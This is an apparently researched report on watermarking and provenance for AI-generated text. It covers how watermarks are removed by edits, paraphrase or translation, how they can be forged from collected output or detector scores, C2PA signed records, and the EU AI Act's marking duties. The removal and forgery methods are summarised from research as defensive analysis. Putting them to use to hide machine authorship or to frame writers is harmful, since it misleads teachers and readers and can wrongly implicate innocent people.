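A model trained on watermarked text can pick up part of the watermark. A distortion-free scheme leaves word probabilities unchanged only on average over all keys, but a provider may use the same key for a very large number of texts. In those texts, certain words follow certain sequences slightly more often than they would without the watermark. A new model trained on these texts also learns these small preferences, even though its developer has neither the key nor any watermarking software.

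Sander and colleagues call a watermark radioactive if it leaves a detectable trace in the text of a model trained on watermarked output. They demonstrated this for TextSeal with distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the output of another, and detected the trace with the original key. An AI company could use such a test to find out whether a competitor had trained a model on its output without permission, and the result would be better evidence than a similarity in style.

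The test works because the company can collect as much of the competitor's output as it wants. Suppose the new model chooses green tokens 50.5% of the time instead of 50%. The average z-score would be only 0.14 in a 200-token text, which is useless as evidence, but 10 in a million tokens. A trace this weak would hardly affect the result for one student's essay, but a stronger one could lead a detector to attribute text to the wrong provider.

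## What removes or forges a text watermark

Any change to the words of a watermarked text weakens the text's match with the provider's key. A student who has a chatbot polish a field report and then puts some sentences back into their own words unintentionally removes part of the watermark. Other people remove a watermark on purpose, or add one to text the provider's model didn't generate.

### How fast edits weaken the signal

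At a target false positive rate of 1%, OpenAI detected textGrain in about 80% of unedited 200-token psychology passages and 95% of unedited 400-token ones. According to 樊, OpenAI also tested 400-token texts at the same target rate after replacing some words with synonyms. Detection fell from 92% to 66% when it replaced 10% of the words, and to 17% when it replaced 25%.

A simple model helps to explain the steep fall. Since each token's score depends on the preceding h tokens as well as the key, changing one token spoils its own score and those of the next h tokens. If someone changes a share e of the tokens at random, a score stays intact only if its own token and the h tokens before it are all unchanged. The share of intact scores is

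(1 − e)^(h+1)

In Google's SynthID-Text, each token's score depends on that token and the four before it (h = 4). Changing 10% of the tokens at random therefore leaves 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the scores intact, and changing 25% leaves 0.75⁵, or 24%.

The detection rate can fall faster than the signal because the detector has a fixed threshold. At a false positive rate of 1%, a text needs a z-score of about 2.33 to be flagged. A detection rate of 92% implies an average z-score of about 3.7, and a 41% drop puts that average just below the threshold.

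| Share changed | Scores intact (h = 4) | Average z | Detected in the model | Detected in OpenAI's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 3.7 | 92% | 92% |
| 10% | 59% | 2.2 | 45% | 66% |
| 25% | 24% | 0.9 | 7% | 17% |

The model illustrates the principle but does not use textGrain's settings. TextGrain was somewhat more robust than the model predicts, perhaps because it uses fewer preceding tokens or because replacing a word differs from changing a random token.

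More text can make up for lost signal, because z grows with the square root of length. With 59% of the scores intact, a text must be about 2.9 times as long to reach the same z. With 24% intact, it must be about 18 times as long, or roughly 7,100 tokens instead of 400. The same proportion of edits that hides the watermark in a short report may therefore leave it detectable in a thesis.

Other watermarks have survived light editing better. In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) tested the two-key method behind Meta's TextSeal on answers averaging 360 tokens. After they replaced 10% of the words, the detector missed only 6.7% of the answers at a false positive rate of 0.1%. But they used a small open model and open-ended questions, which allow many possible wordings and so make watermarking easier. In *EntroBench*, Qin, Tu and colleagues compared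 eight watermarking methods on seven tasks and found that they performed inconsistently across three levels of entropy. A good result on open-ended questions may therefore not hold for a list of measurements.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee calculated how editing and predictable wording together affect watermark detection. By their formulas, in a 10,000-token text where the most likely token always has a probability of about 90%, textGrain remains detectable if more than roughly 10% of the tokens still carry the watermark, while the Gumbel method needs only about 3%. These limits ignore constant factors, so they show only that the combination weakens textGrain more. They also designed a new textGrain detector. In theory, its miss rate falls faster with text length than that of OpenAI's published method, which adds up the scores, so better software might detect the watermark in some edited texts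 that the published method misses.

### Translation and mixing with human text

Translation replaces every token, so the new text matches the old key only by chance. If Claude writes the field report in English and a program without a watermark translates it into Portuguese, the watermark disappears. But if the student writes the report in Portuguese and has Claude translate it into English, Claude chooses all the English words. The translation may then carry a strong watermark, even though the student made every observation and wrote every sentence of the original.

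*Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google's SynthID* (2025) tested SynthID-Text against paraphrasing, synonym substitution, mixing with other text, and translation into another language and back. The watermark's vulnerability to round-trip translation correlated with the quality of the machine translation, so results from one translation program may not hold for another, or for a later version of the same program.

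Inserting human text weakens a watermark much less than changing words throughout. If someone inserts a 200-token human passage into the middle of a 400-token watermarked text, with h = 4, only the four scores right after the insertion lose their context. The human passage adds random variation, which lowers the average z from 3.7 to about 3.0 and the detection rate from 92% to about 75%. A detector that searches for watermarked sections, as TextSeal's does, could recover some of that loss.

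### Whether every watermark can be removed

The tests so far concern particular watermarks. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, made a general argument against all of them. They call a watermark weak if it withstands only specified changes, such as copying or a limited number of edits. A strong watermark is one that an attacker with limited computing power cannot remove without making the text significantly worse. They proved that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

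1. The attacker can tell whether a changed text is still as good an answer to the prompt as the original.
2. The attacker can make random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and a manageable number of them can lead from any good answer to practically any other.

The proof relies on the detector's low false positive rate. If a detector flags 1% of texts written without the key, then about 99% of the good answers to a prompt must count as unmarked. The attacker, who needs neither the key nor any knowledge of the scheme, keeps changing the text and rejects any change that lowers its quality. These changes move the text randomly through the set of good answers until it no longer depends on the starting text or the key. The detector then flags it no more often than other unmarked text.

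The final text doesn't have to mean the same thing as the first. For an essay assignment, it only has to be good enough to get the same grade. This freedom is much less useful for a field report, which has to keep its dates and temperatures.

If a prompt has only one good answer, an attacker can't replace it with another, but Zhang and colleagues argue that such an answer can't carry a watermark either, because the model had no choice of words. They also expect their first assumption, that the attacker can judge the quality of a text, to become easier to satisfy as models get better at this.

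In the experiments, the average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for a green-list watermark, and from 8.2 to 1.5 and from 3.5 to 0.7 for two others. GPT-4 only slightly preferred the original texts to the altered ones. The tests used a cutoff of 1.645, which allows 5% false positives. Since the green-list average was still close to that cutoff, perhaps half of those altered texts would have exceeded it, though far fewer would exceed the stricter cutoffs that a school would need.

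Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, tested both assumptions and found that neither held well in practice. To test the second, they started from one of two answers to the same prompt, made up to 1,000 successive changes, and asked language models which answer the result came from. The models chose correctly in all 4,555 tests, so the changes had not removed the traces of the original answer. The researchers suspect that good answers fall into separate groups, and that small changes can't lead from one group to another without lowering the quality along the way. For example, a story like *Star Wars* can hardly be turned into *The Lord of the Rings* in small steps without becoming incoherent in between.

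They tested the first assumption by comparing automated judges with human ones on 795 changed texts. The best automated judge scored only 77% on F1, which combines precision and recall. The full attack, run on three watermarks with seven kinds of changes, removed the watermark 26% of the time on average. After human reviewers excluded texts that had become worse, the success rate fell to about 10%.

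The combinations behind that average varied widely. One removed the watermark in 75% of cases, or 49% after the human review, while several others never succeeded. The reviewers were ten volunteers who read at most 20 texts per combination. A text counted as clean only if its score was within two standard deviations of the unmarked average, which corresponds to a false positive rate of about 2.3%. A detector with a lower false positive rate would have missed more of the altered texts.

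The finding that every text remained traceable to its source is also weaker evidence for watermarks than it looks, because a paraphrase can lose its watermark and still usually be easy to match with the original by content. Milis and colleagues had a small open model paraphrase watermarked answers once, without access to a detector. This hid between 70% and 95% of the watermarks, depending on the scheme, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. By an automatic measure, the paraphrases stayed close to the originals, although no human judged their quality. *Sandcastles in the Storm* is therefore good evidence that one general attack is slow and unreliable, but not that watermarks survive ordinary rewriting.

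Both sides of this debate assume that the attacker has no equally good model without a watermark. Harel-Canada and colleagues say so explicitly, since an attacker with such a model could use it to generate a new answer. For everyday tasks, many people do have one. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose developer has published its internal numbers, controls how it draws each token and can leave the watermark out. An open model may be good enough for a 500-word field report, and the detector then has no watermark to find, however well watermarks resist editing.

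### How someone can fake a watermark

A forged text carries a provider's watermark although the provider's model did not write it. One way to forge a text is to change a few important words in genuine output. If an editor changes 1% of the tokens and h is 4, about 95% of the scores stay intact, so the detector will almost certainly still find the watermark, even if one of the changes inserts a name into a defamatory sentence. A watermark that survives honest corrections also survives this kind of tampering, because the detector doesn't measure what the words mean.

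According to Milis and colleagues, *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović et al., 2024) showed that a forger can also reconstruct much of a green-list watermark from a large collection of marked text. The attack exploits the same small preferences for certain words that a model picks up when trained on watermarked text. The forger can then favour those words in a new text without having the key. Jovanović and colleagues assumed that the forger knew the function that turns the key into green lists, but later researchers extended the attack to unknown functions.

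Using more preceding tokens (a larger h) makes a watermark harder to forge but easier to remove, so a provider has to trade one protection for the other. With h = 2, the pattern repeats often, and Milis and colleagues could forge most texts in their tests by learning from a collection. With h = 3, their success rate was at most 3%, because there are far more three-token combinations to learn. But after random changes to 25% of the tokens, 42% of the scores would stay intact with h = 2, and only 32% with h = 3.

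Distortion-free watermarks also leave traces that outsiders can find. ETH SRI Lab's *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark* reports that an outsider can detect whether a model uses SynthID-Text. Detection falls far short of forgery, but a would-be forger could use it to find models with a pattern worth studying.

Milis and colleagues describe one proposed defence against forgery, in which the provider switches randomly between several keys. A genuine text then matches only one key, while a text forged from a collection that mixes keys tends to match several. Other researchers have developed a statistical test for the correlations typical of learned forgeries.

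A forged watermark can get a provider blamed for text its model never produced. It can also harm an innocent writer. For example, a classmate could take a student's unpolished report, make a version that carries a chatbot's watermark, and send it to the teacher as the student's original. The detector would correctly find the watermark, but the teacher could wrongly conclude that the student had used the chatbot. The classmate might not even need to forge the watermark, because having the chatbot polish the report would add a genuine one, and neither kind identifies who added it.

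A very low false positive rate does not protect the student in this situation. The rate applies only when the writer chose words without regard to the key, so a low rate means a chance match is unlikely but does not measure how likely a deliberate forgery is. The student would need other evidence, such as an earlier copy of the report with different wording.

### Whether a public detector would help attackers

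OpenAI limits access to its detector for two reasons. The company says the detector may miss watermarks or return false positives, and the public might misread these results. Xiang Li, who helped develop textGrain, told 樊 that attackers with unrestricted access could revise a text and resubmit it until the detector found nothing. Li would want limits on who can use the detector and how often, even if OpenAI eventually opens it to more people.

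Milis and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, measured how much attackers would gain. They tested removal on 1,000 watermarked answers and forgery on 1,000 human-written answers, and varied what the detector revealed. The table shows how often attacks on the two-key Gumbel method succeeded.

| What the detector reveals | Removed by paraphrasing | Removed by changing 10% of words | Forged by changing 10% of words |
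|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no access) | 82% | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| Yes or no | 93% | 8.4% | 0.1% |
| A score for every token | 99.5% | 98% | 48% |

A detector that reveals token scores is dangerous, and one that reveals only the text's overall p-value, the probability that an unmarked text would score as high, is almost as dangerous. An attacker can estimate a token's score by checking how the p-value changes without that token. A yes-or-no answer helps attackers much less. It made paraphrasing somewhat more effective and let attackers change the text less, but forgeries succeeded no more often than chance. Each attempt also requires a query, so limiting queries would slow attackers down.

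Li's objection is therefore right in principle, but the added risk is modest because paraphrasing already works well without a detector. These figures come from the researchers' copies of the watermarks on open models. The versions companies deploy have secret keys and settings and may behave differently.

Milis and colleagues also propose publishing only half of a two-key watermark like TextSeal's. The public detector uses one key, while the provider keeps the other and runs a full detector with both. The two keys should give similar scores on untampered text. An attacker who uses the public detector as a guide changes mainly the public key's score, which creates a gap between the two scores.

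Suppose a human text of 200 tokens scores about 200 on each key, as expected without a watermark. A forger raises the public score to 300, but the private score stays at 200. The average is now 250, high enough for the full detector to find a watermark. But the gap of 100 is suspicious, because the difference between the two scores of an untouched human text has a standard deviation of only about 20. The provider's software checks the gap by swapping the two keys' scores at random positions thousands of times and counting how often a gap as large appears by chance, which avoids assuming a particular distribution.

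This test caught most of the strong forgeries, but it did worse against attackers who knew about it and stopped before the gap became too large. With access to token scores, these attackers could change 20% of the words in a human text and pass both of the provider's tests up to 45% of the time. This is a serious risk for anyone a forger wants to frame, although the attack requires far more information than a yes-or-no detector would give.

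Splitting the watermark also has drawbacks for honest users. The public detector has only half of the signal, so it misses more edited text. After random changes to 20% of the words, it missed 63% of the watermarked answers, compared with 27% for the full detector. Unmarked text also goes through two tests instead of one, which raises its chance of at least one false flag from 0.1% to about 0.2%. A forged text that triggers the public detector could damage a writer's reputation before the provider runs its private test.

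Milis and colleagues still see good reasons to publish half. Someone who receives an email could check whether an AI agent wrote it, and a platform could combine several companies' public detectors without negotiating with each company. Nobody tries to remove the watermark from most such text. For these uses, a yes-or-no detector with a limit on queries seems defensible, provided nobody treats its answer as proof against a writer.

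Cryptographic signatures could allow a detector to be fully public without making forgery easier. The provider would sign the text with a private key and hide the signature in the word choices. Anyone could check the signature with a public key, but only the provider could create a valid signature. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) proves that such watermarks exist if certain components do. One component must summarise the text in n bits that stay the same when someone edits it lightly. Another must hide at least δ + n bits in the text, where δ is the length of the signature, and keep them readable after editing.

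An ordinary text has little room for a digital signature. One common type is 512 bits long. Even if every token carried 1.36 bits of entropy, as the choice between "grey", "overcast" and "damp" does, 200 tokens could hold at most 272 bits. Milis and colleagues conclude that no existing cryptographic watermark is robust, fast and publicly checkable at the same time. A signature is much easier to attach to a file, which has room for it outside the text.

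## Signed records of origin and of the writing process

The word choices in a short text have too little room for a cryptographic signature, but a file can carry one alongside the text. Signing combines a hash function with a pair of keys. A hash function turns any file into a short code of fixed length, and even a tiny change to the file produces a completely different code. SHA-256, a common hash function, gives "hello" a code beginning 2cf24dba and "Hello" a code beginning 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 code.

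A signer uses a private key to compute a digital signature from a file's hash. Anyone can check the signature against the hash with the matching public key, but producing a signature requires the private key. A valid signature therefore shows that someone with the private key signed exactly these contents.

### From the writing program to the reader

Suppose the student's word processor supports Content Credentials. The student drafts the field report in it, polishes the draft with a built-in chatbot and exports a PDF. C2PA (2025), the industry coalition that publishes the standard, describes the parts of the record. The word processor would create one as follows:

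1. It writes assertions, which are statements about the file. One required assertion lists actions such as "created" and "edited", and a label identifies any that an AI system performed.
2. It computes a hash of the file, leaving out the space reserved for the record, and stores the hash in another required assertion. This ties the record to the file.
3. It lists the assertions in a claim and signs the claim with a private key.
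4. It adds a certificate, in which a certificate authority confirms who owns the key. It can also add a time-stamp from an independent service.
5. It embeds the whole record in the PDF.

The private key normally belongs to the maker of the word processor, not to the student. *Identity Assertion* (2024), a draft extension from the Creator Assertions Working Group, lets a named person add a statement about their own role.

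A teacher can open the PDF in a checking program, which recomputes the hash, tests the signature with the public key, and checks that the certificate authority is on C2PA's list of trusted authorities. If all three checks succeed, the word processor's maker vouches for the listed actions, and the report has not changed since it was signed. Anthropic's checker for files from Claude is free and available to everyone, unlike its watermark detector.

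### What happens after an edit or a copy

Suppose a classmate changes "overcast" to "sunny" in the PDF, using a program that does not support Content Credentials. The hash no longer matches, so the checker reports a problem. It would report the same problem for a corrected spelling mistake, because a hash doesn't show what changed or how much. A program that supports Content Credentials would write a new record and keep the old one in the file's history.

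The classmate could also delete the record and leave no sign that it existed. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), screenshots and most uploads remove records too.

Copying text into an email also loses the record, but attaching the PDF preserves it if the mail system delivers the file unchanged. C2PA's remedy for lost records is to keep a copy online and find it through a watermark or a fingerprint of the content, but text watermarks have their own weaknesses.

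### Records made of invisible characters

In January 2026, version 2.3 of C2PA's *Content Credentials* standard introduced a way to attach a record to plain text, such as an email. The method uses 256 invisible Unicode characters called variation selectors, which normally select one form of the character before them, such as a plain or a coloured heart. Since a byte also has 256 possible values, a program can turn each byte of the record into one selector. It places the selectors at the end of the text, and the hash covers only the visible part.

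This solves the space problem, although the record may be much larger than the text. A 5,000-byte record becomes 5,000 invisible characters, which take up almost 20 kilobytes in the usual encoding, compared with about three kilobytes for the visible text of a 500-word report.

Constable and Hadley (2026) object in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* that the method breaks Unicode's rules for variation selectors, though they think it is unlikely to disrupt searching or the display of text. According to minutes from the Unicode Consortium, its technical committee discussed the method's fragility and security and recommended formal contact with C2PA. Software that removes irregular characters could accidentally delete the record.

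Version 2.4, from April 2026, keeps the method as a last resort, to be used only where no other method is feasible, according to the documentation of the software library *c2pa_unstructured_text*. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* lists the two alternatives: a visible block in a comment or at the top of a structured text file, and an element in the code of a web page. A reader who copies a paragraph from the web page still does not copy the record.

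Whether invisible characters survive copying depends on the software. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) put 130 of them into a text and counted how many remained after various steps.

| Step | Invisible characters left, out of 130 |
|---|---|
| Posting on Reddit, LinkedIn or Wikipedia | 130 |
| Entering the text in ChatGPT | 32 |
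| Copying from a PDF in Chrome | 19 |
| Copying from a PDF in Acrobat | 6 |
| Copying from a PDF in Firefox | 0 |

The results for websites are encouraging, but in *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (2026), copying and pasting with re-encoding removed every inserted invisible character in every language tested. Some invisible characters may survive better than others, but losing even one corrupts a signed record.

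Even when copying preserves every character, the record survives only if someone copies the whole text. A student who pastes only the first three paragraphs of a report into an email leaves out the invisible characters at the end. Pasting only the last paragraph may include them, but the hash then fails because most of the report is missing. Retyping removes all the invisible characters, as *Innamark* (2025) found for every method it tested that hides data in special characters.

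### An author who signs a chatbot's essay

A signature proves that the holder of a key vouched for a file's exact bytes, not that a person composed the text. If an author asks a chatbot for an essay, retypes it in a word processor and signs the file with a verified identity, the hash will match, the signature will be valid and the certificate will be genuine. The record will correctly list the essay as created and edited in the word processor, but it will omit the chatbot because the word processor had no contact with it.

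Better cryptography would not expose this author, because checking a signature cannot reveal events that nobody recorded (*Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, 2026). The author could even add a signed statement that no AI was involved. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) notes that a valid signature does not certify the truth of the statements it covers.

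The signature still has some value, because the author cannot easily deny having vouched for the essay. A publisher whose contract forbids machine-written work could hold the author to that assurance. As *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) argues, trust in the content depends on trust in the signer.

A record from a chatbot's provider is better evidence of where a file came from, because the provider's software handled the file and the provider has little reason to invent its involvement. But the record may not show who wrote the words, because people also use chatbots to proofread or convert existing work.

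A problem like the author's has already occurred with cameras. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Adam Horshack got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one checking tool still reported the image's signature as valid, another reported it as invalid, and neither reported the revocation.

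Golaszewski and colleagues found further weaknesses in versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the standard. Nothing in the signed data refers to the time-stamp, so someone can replace it without detection. A student who uses the date to show that their draft existed before a classmate's would therefore have weaker evidence than the checker's display suggests. Records can also stop passing the check when certificates expire. An image from an Arizona government pilot passed in January 2025, but the unchanged file failed a year later. C2PA says that a trusted time-stamp keeps a record valid after its certificate expires. The researchers advise against relying on the standard for legal evidence until C2PA fixes these problems.

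### Logs of drafting and typing

A word processor can keep a log of the writing process that includes every keystroke with its time, along with deletions, pasted passages and saved versions. For the field report, the log could show the student typing "cold and with many clouds", working on the draft for an hour, and then accepting the chatbot's "overcast". Neither a watermark nor an ordinary Content Credential gives such direct evidence of what the student contributed.

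Such a log easily reveals an essay that was pasted in all at once, but an essay copied out by hand is harder to recognise. *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection* (2026) argues that keystroke timing shows that someone typed a text, not that they composed it. People who copy do type somewhat differently from people who compose, by about 1.28 standard deviations in the study. If both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same spread, a cutoff that wrongly flags 1% of honest writers catches only 15% of people who copy, and one that wrongly flags 5% catches 36%.

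*Test Security in Remote Testing Age* (2024) is more optimistic, citing work then in preparation that reliably distinguished copying from drafting by keystroke patterns. Both accounts may be right, because the pessimistic one concerns detectors that use only timing, while a full log also shows how sentences developed. Test takers who copy without trying to hide it should also be easier to catch than those who deliberately pause and make false starts.

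Software can simulate the typing as well. One proposed test divides the standard deviation of the gaps between keystrokes by their average, a ratio called the coefficient of variation. If a person's gaps average 200 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 120, the coefficient is 0.6. A program that types a chatbot's essay and draws each gap at random from a recording of that person will also score about 0.6. A convincing history of abandoned sentences and revisions takes more effort to fake, but a chatbot could write the intermediate drafts too.

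Logs are therefore more useful for supporting an honest writer than for catching a determined cheat. A student who can show several days of drafts and explain the changes in conversation has good evidence that they did the work.

A log seriously intrudes on the writer's privacy because it preserves deleted sentences and shows when the writer worked and for how long. *Test Security in Remote Testing Age* reports that typing patterns can identify a person, which makes them useful for catching impostors in exams. For the same reason, anyone who obtains the log could try to recognise the student's typing elsewhere. Keeping the log on the student's own computer, and sharing it only in a dispute, would reduce this risk.

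### Searching a provider's past outputs

A chatbot's provider could search its own records for the essay. The search that Krishna and colleagues proposed compares texts by meaning, so it could find the chatbot's essay even after the author had retyped or paraphrased it.

Their test had a 1% false positive rate when searching 15 million stored texts, but a large provider might have to search billions. If a database were 100 times as large, and each group of 15 million texts had an independent 1% chance of producing a false match, a search at the same threshold would wrongly match 63% of human texts. The provider could require closer matches, but it would then miss more heavily paraphrased texts. Short texts on common subjects would be especially difficult, since thousands of people may have asked for a report about a cold, cloudy day.

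If the student had used the chatbot to polish a draft, the stored conversation would be more informative than the match, because an investigator could compare the student's version with the chatbot's. The conversation's date could also help if a classmate had pasted the finished report into the chatbot to create a false match. But the search covers only one provider, and finds nothing if the author used an open model on a private computer.

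Storing a chatbot's output so that it can be searched later puts the privacy of all its users at risk, including people whose writing nobody questions. A thief or a court order could expose their private letters, medical questions and unpublished work. Even if the search tool answered only yes or no, an employer could submit an employee's complaint and learn that the employee had probably written it with a chatbot. Restricting who may search would prevent some of this misuse, but the provider would still hold the texts.

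### Proof that an account belongs to a person

*Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a credential that lets people show a website that they are human without revealing who they are. The credential contains no information about any particular text. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that an applicant is a real person and gives each person at most one credential. The person's device can then prove to a website that it holds a valid credential without showing which one.

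Under this design, each website sees only a pseudonym, and a person has a different one on every site. Websites therefore cannot link a person's accounts, even if they share data with each other or with the issuer. A site can still recognise and refuse a second registration with the same credential. This would make it much harder for one operator to run 500 automated accounts that pose as 500 people.

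The author with the chatbot's essay would also pass this test, because the author is a real person. People could also lend or sell their credentials, and someone eligible with several issuers could hold one from each. The limit of one per issuer restricts such abuse but does not prevent it. Adler and colleagues propose a design and argue for it, so their paper does not show how well a large system would work.

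Users give up privacy mainly at enrolment, when the issuer may need an identity document, a visit in person or a scan of the face or eyes. People without documents may have no way to obtain a credential. After enrolment, users depend on the issuer and the software to implement the cryptography correctly. If many websites required a credential, people who could not get one, or did not trust any issuer, would lose access to places where they can now write anonymously.

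### What a missing record means

A text may lack a signed record because a chatbot wrote it and someone removed the provider's credential, but also because the writer's software never made one or someone pasted the words into an email. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), the company's checker does not indicate where an image came from if it finds neither metadata nor a watermark. C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without credentials, and says it does not want to create a two-tier system.

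A missing record is stronger evidence of machine writing when more honest writers keep records. Suppose people wrote 900 of 1,000 essays and a chatbot wrote the other 100, none of which has a convincing record of human drafting. The table shows the chatbot's share of the essays without a record.

| Honest writers who keep a record | Human essays without one | Chatbot essays without one | Chatbot's share |
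|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 855 | 100 | 10.5% |
| 50% | 450 | 100 | 18% |
| 95% | 45 | 100 | 69% |

If only 5% of honest writers keep records, a missing record raises the probability of machine writing from 10% to 10.5%, which is practically no evidence. If 95% keep them, a missing record raises it to 69%, which is substantial evidence, but 45 honest writers would still fall under suspicion. That 69% would fall to 53% if half of the people who submitted a chatbot's essay also faked a record. If they faked records as often as honest writers kept them, a missing record would not be evidence of machine writing.

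A school could require everyone to write in software that logs the process, so that a larger share of honest writers would have records. A missing log would then be a good reason to ask a student what happened, but the school would also hold a detailed record of how every student types.

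## What the law requires and what providers have deployed

A text carries a watermark or a signed record only if the company behind the software adds one. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers, the firms that supply AI systems under their own names, to mark their systems' text output so that software can recognise it. It also requires deployers, the people or firms that use these systems professionally, to tell readers when a model wrote or altered certain published texts.

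### What providers must mark

The mark only has to be machine-readable, so an invisible watermark qualifies. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the provider must also offer a way to detect the mark, with a result that people can read. The guidelines come from the EU's executive and are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

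Marking and detection methods must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable. In the guidelines, a reliable method distinguishes a provider's output from other text under normal conditions, and a robust one still does so after common edits and deliberate attacks. Interoperable methods work together across companies. These requirements apply only as far as technically feasible, taking into account cost and the state of the art. A provider would therefore probably not break the law just because a paraphrasing tool can remove its watermark.

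The duty does not cover all text. The table applies the guidelines to some common requests.

| What the user asks for | Must the provider mark the result? |
|---|---|
| A new report or article | Yes |
| A summary of a text | Yes |
| A rewrite that changes style, structure and meaning | Yes |
| Corrected grammar and spelling | No |
| Minor polishing that leaves style and meaning alone | No |
| A translation | No |
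| Computer code, including its comments | No |
| A single word or an image caption | No |

Changing the student's "cold and with many clouds" to "cold and overcast" is probably minor polishing. But models often change more than a user intends, and removing most of the "I"s from a field report would arguably give it a new style. A chatbot can produce both text that must be marked and text that is exempt in the same conversation. The guidelines don't stop a provider from marking the exempt text too, so a watermark is not evidence that the law required one.

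According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, a business that builds another company's model into its own branded chatbot is very likely the provider of that chatbot, even though it did not train the model. A provider outside the EU also has to comply if people use its system's output in the EU.

### What deployers must disclose

The deployer's duty is much narrower, applying only to text published to inform the public on a matter of public interest. According to Barnes & Thornburg, the Commission's list of such matters includes politics, public services, justice, public health, the environment and consumer safety, as well as economic or scientific developments open to public debate. Ordinary marketing does not automatically count.

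Even then, the deployer need not disclose that the text is AI-generated if someone has reviewed it or exercised editorial control over it, and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A press officer who uses a chatbot to write a release about a drug recall can publish it without a label after checking the facts and correcting any errors, provided the officer takes responsibility for the result. Checking only the grammar would not be enough, according to the law firm. An invisible watermark would probably not replace the label, since the Commission has already ruled that deepfakes need a disclosure people can see.

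None of this obliges the student to tell the teacher about the chatbot. A field report handed in to a teacher is not published to inform the public, and the Act does not treat people as deployers when they use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Any duty to disclose would have to come from the school's own rules.

### When the duties apply

The EU postponed part of the provider's duty shortly before it was due to begin. The dates below come from the Commission, except the last, which comes from *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) by the law firm Freshfields.

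| Date | What happened or will happen |
|---|---|
| 10 June 2026 | Publication of the Code of Practice |
| 20 July 2026 | Publication of the Commission's guidelines |
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50 applies to deployers and to providers of new systems |
| 2 December 2026 | Providers must also mark output from systems that were on the market before 2 August |
| 2 February 2027 | Providers that signed the Code must make their watermark detectors interoperable |

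According to a headline in the trade publication PPC Land (2026), the maximum penalty is 3% of a company's turnover. The transition period for older systems ended only days ago, so it is too early to judge how strictly national authorities will enforce the rules.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* is meant to reduce providers' uncertainty about what legal terms such as "robust" require. Six independent experts led the drafting, with more than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments. Signing is voluntary, but the legal duties apply either way. The Commission has judged the Code adequate, so signatories can rely on it to demonstrate compliance. A company that chooses another method must show that it is adequate, and authorities in different member states will assess it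 separately.

For most content, the Code requires at least two layers of marking, such as signed metadata and a watermark. Free-form text needs only one because it cannot carry metadata. Freshfields reports that providers must watermark such text only when it is longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. The student's whole report would exceed that limit, but a single rewritten paragraph might not. Even when text is slightly over the limit, a detector may fail to find the watermark.

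The reasoning behind the layers appears in a study the Commission ordered from an outside expert. In *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, Puccetti (2026) sorted the available techniques into five groups and found that none met all the legal requirements. For example, robust watermarks can be forged, and signed records are easy to delete.

Even when a provider uses both, a forger can delete the signed record from a file, change a few words, and pass off the result as the chatbot's own, because the watermark remains. Puccetti nevertheless recommends the combination for general-purpose chatbots, with stored outputs and style-based detectors as possible additions. The final Code makes stored outputs optional. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, it also makes style-based detection optional, on the grounds that methods that work without a mark are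 not yet mature enough.

Signatories must normally let people use their detectors for free. A provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge a fair fee for unusually heavy use if its detector is expensive to run. Regulators, police, the media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and civil society organisations always get free, unlimited access. Signatories must also prohibit users from removing marks, although a ban in the terms of use will not stop someone who intends to deceive.

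The Code gives deployers three optional EU icons and explains how to use the exemption for human review. To qualify, a newspaper must name the person with editorial responsibility and document how its review process works. The newspaper does not have to record each review, which saves work but makes it harder to prove that an editor read a particular article.

### Who signed the Code

About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026. By 18 November, the European Commission listed 266, of which 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 had signed both. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the provider section. The list does not include Amazon, xAI, or the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. These companies still have to obey Article 50 if they offer AI systems in the EU, but they will have to prove compliance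 in some other way.

The number of signatories is a poor measure of how much text carries a mark. Many signatories are small firms, and others are broadcasters, advertising agencies or public bodies that use other organizations' models. A handful of companies produce most chatbot text, so their decisions affect that amount far more.

### How the rollouts differ

By December 2026, the three providers with the best-documented rollouts had made quite different choices.

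| Provider | Text that carries a watermark | Who may use the text detector |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All text from supported models, worldwide | Eligible organisations and some business customers |
| OpenAI | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU; API text worldwide if the customer opts in | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
| Google | Most of its generated text; Gemini since 2024 | Early testers, with a waiting list, when it opened in 2025 |

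Anthropic watermarks text from every Claude model launched since August and from many earlier ones. The watermark is also present when customers use Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Users cannot switch it off. With six older models, a developer who changes the temperature, top-k or top-p setting from its default may unintentionally make the watermark unreliable.

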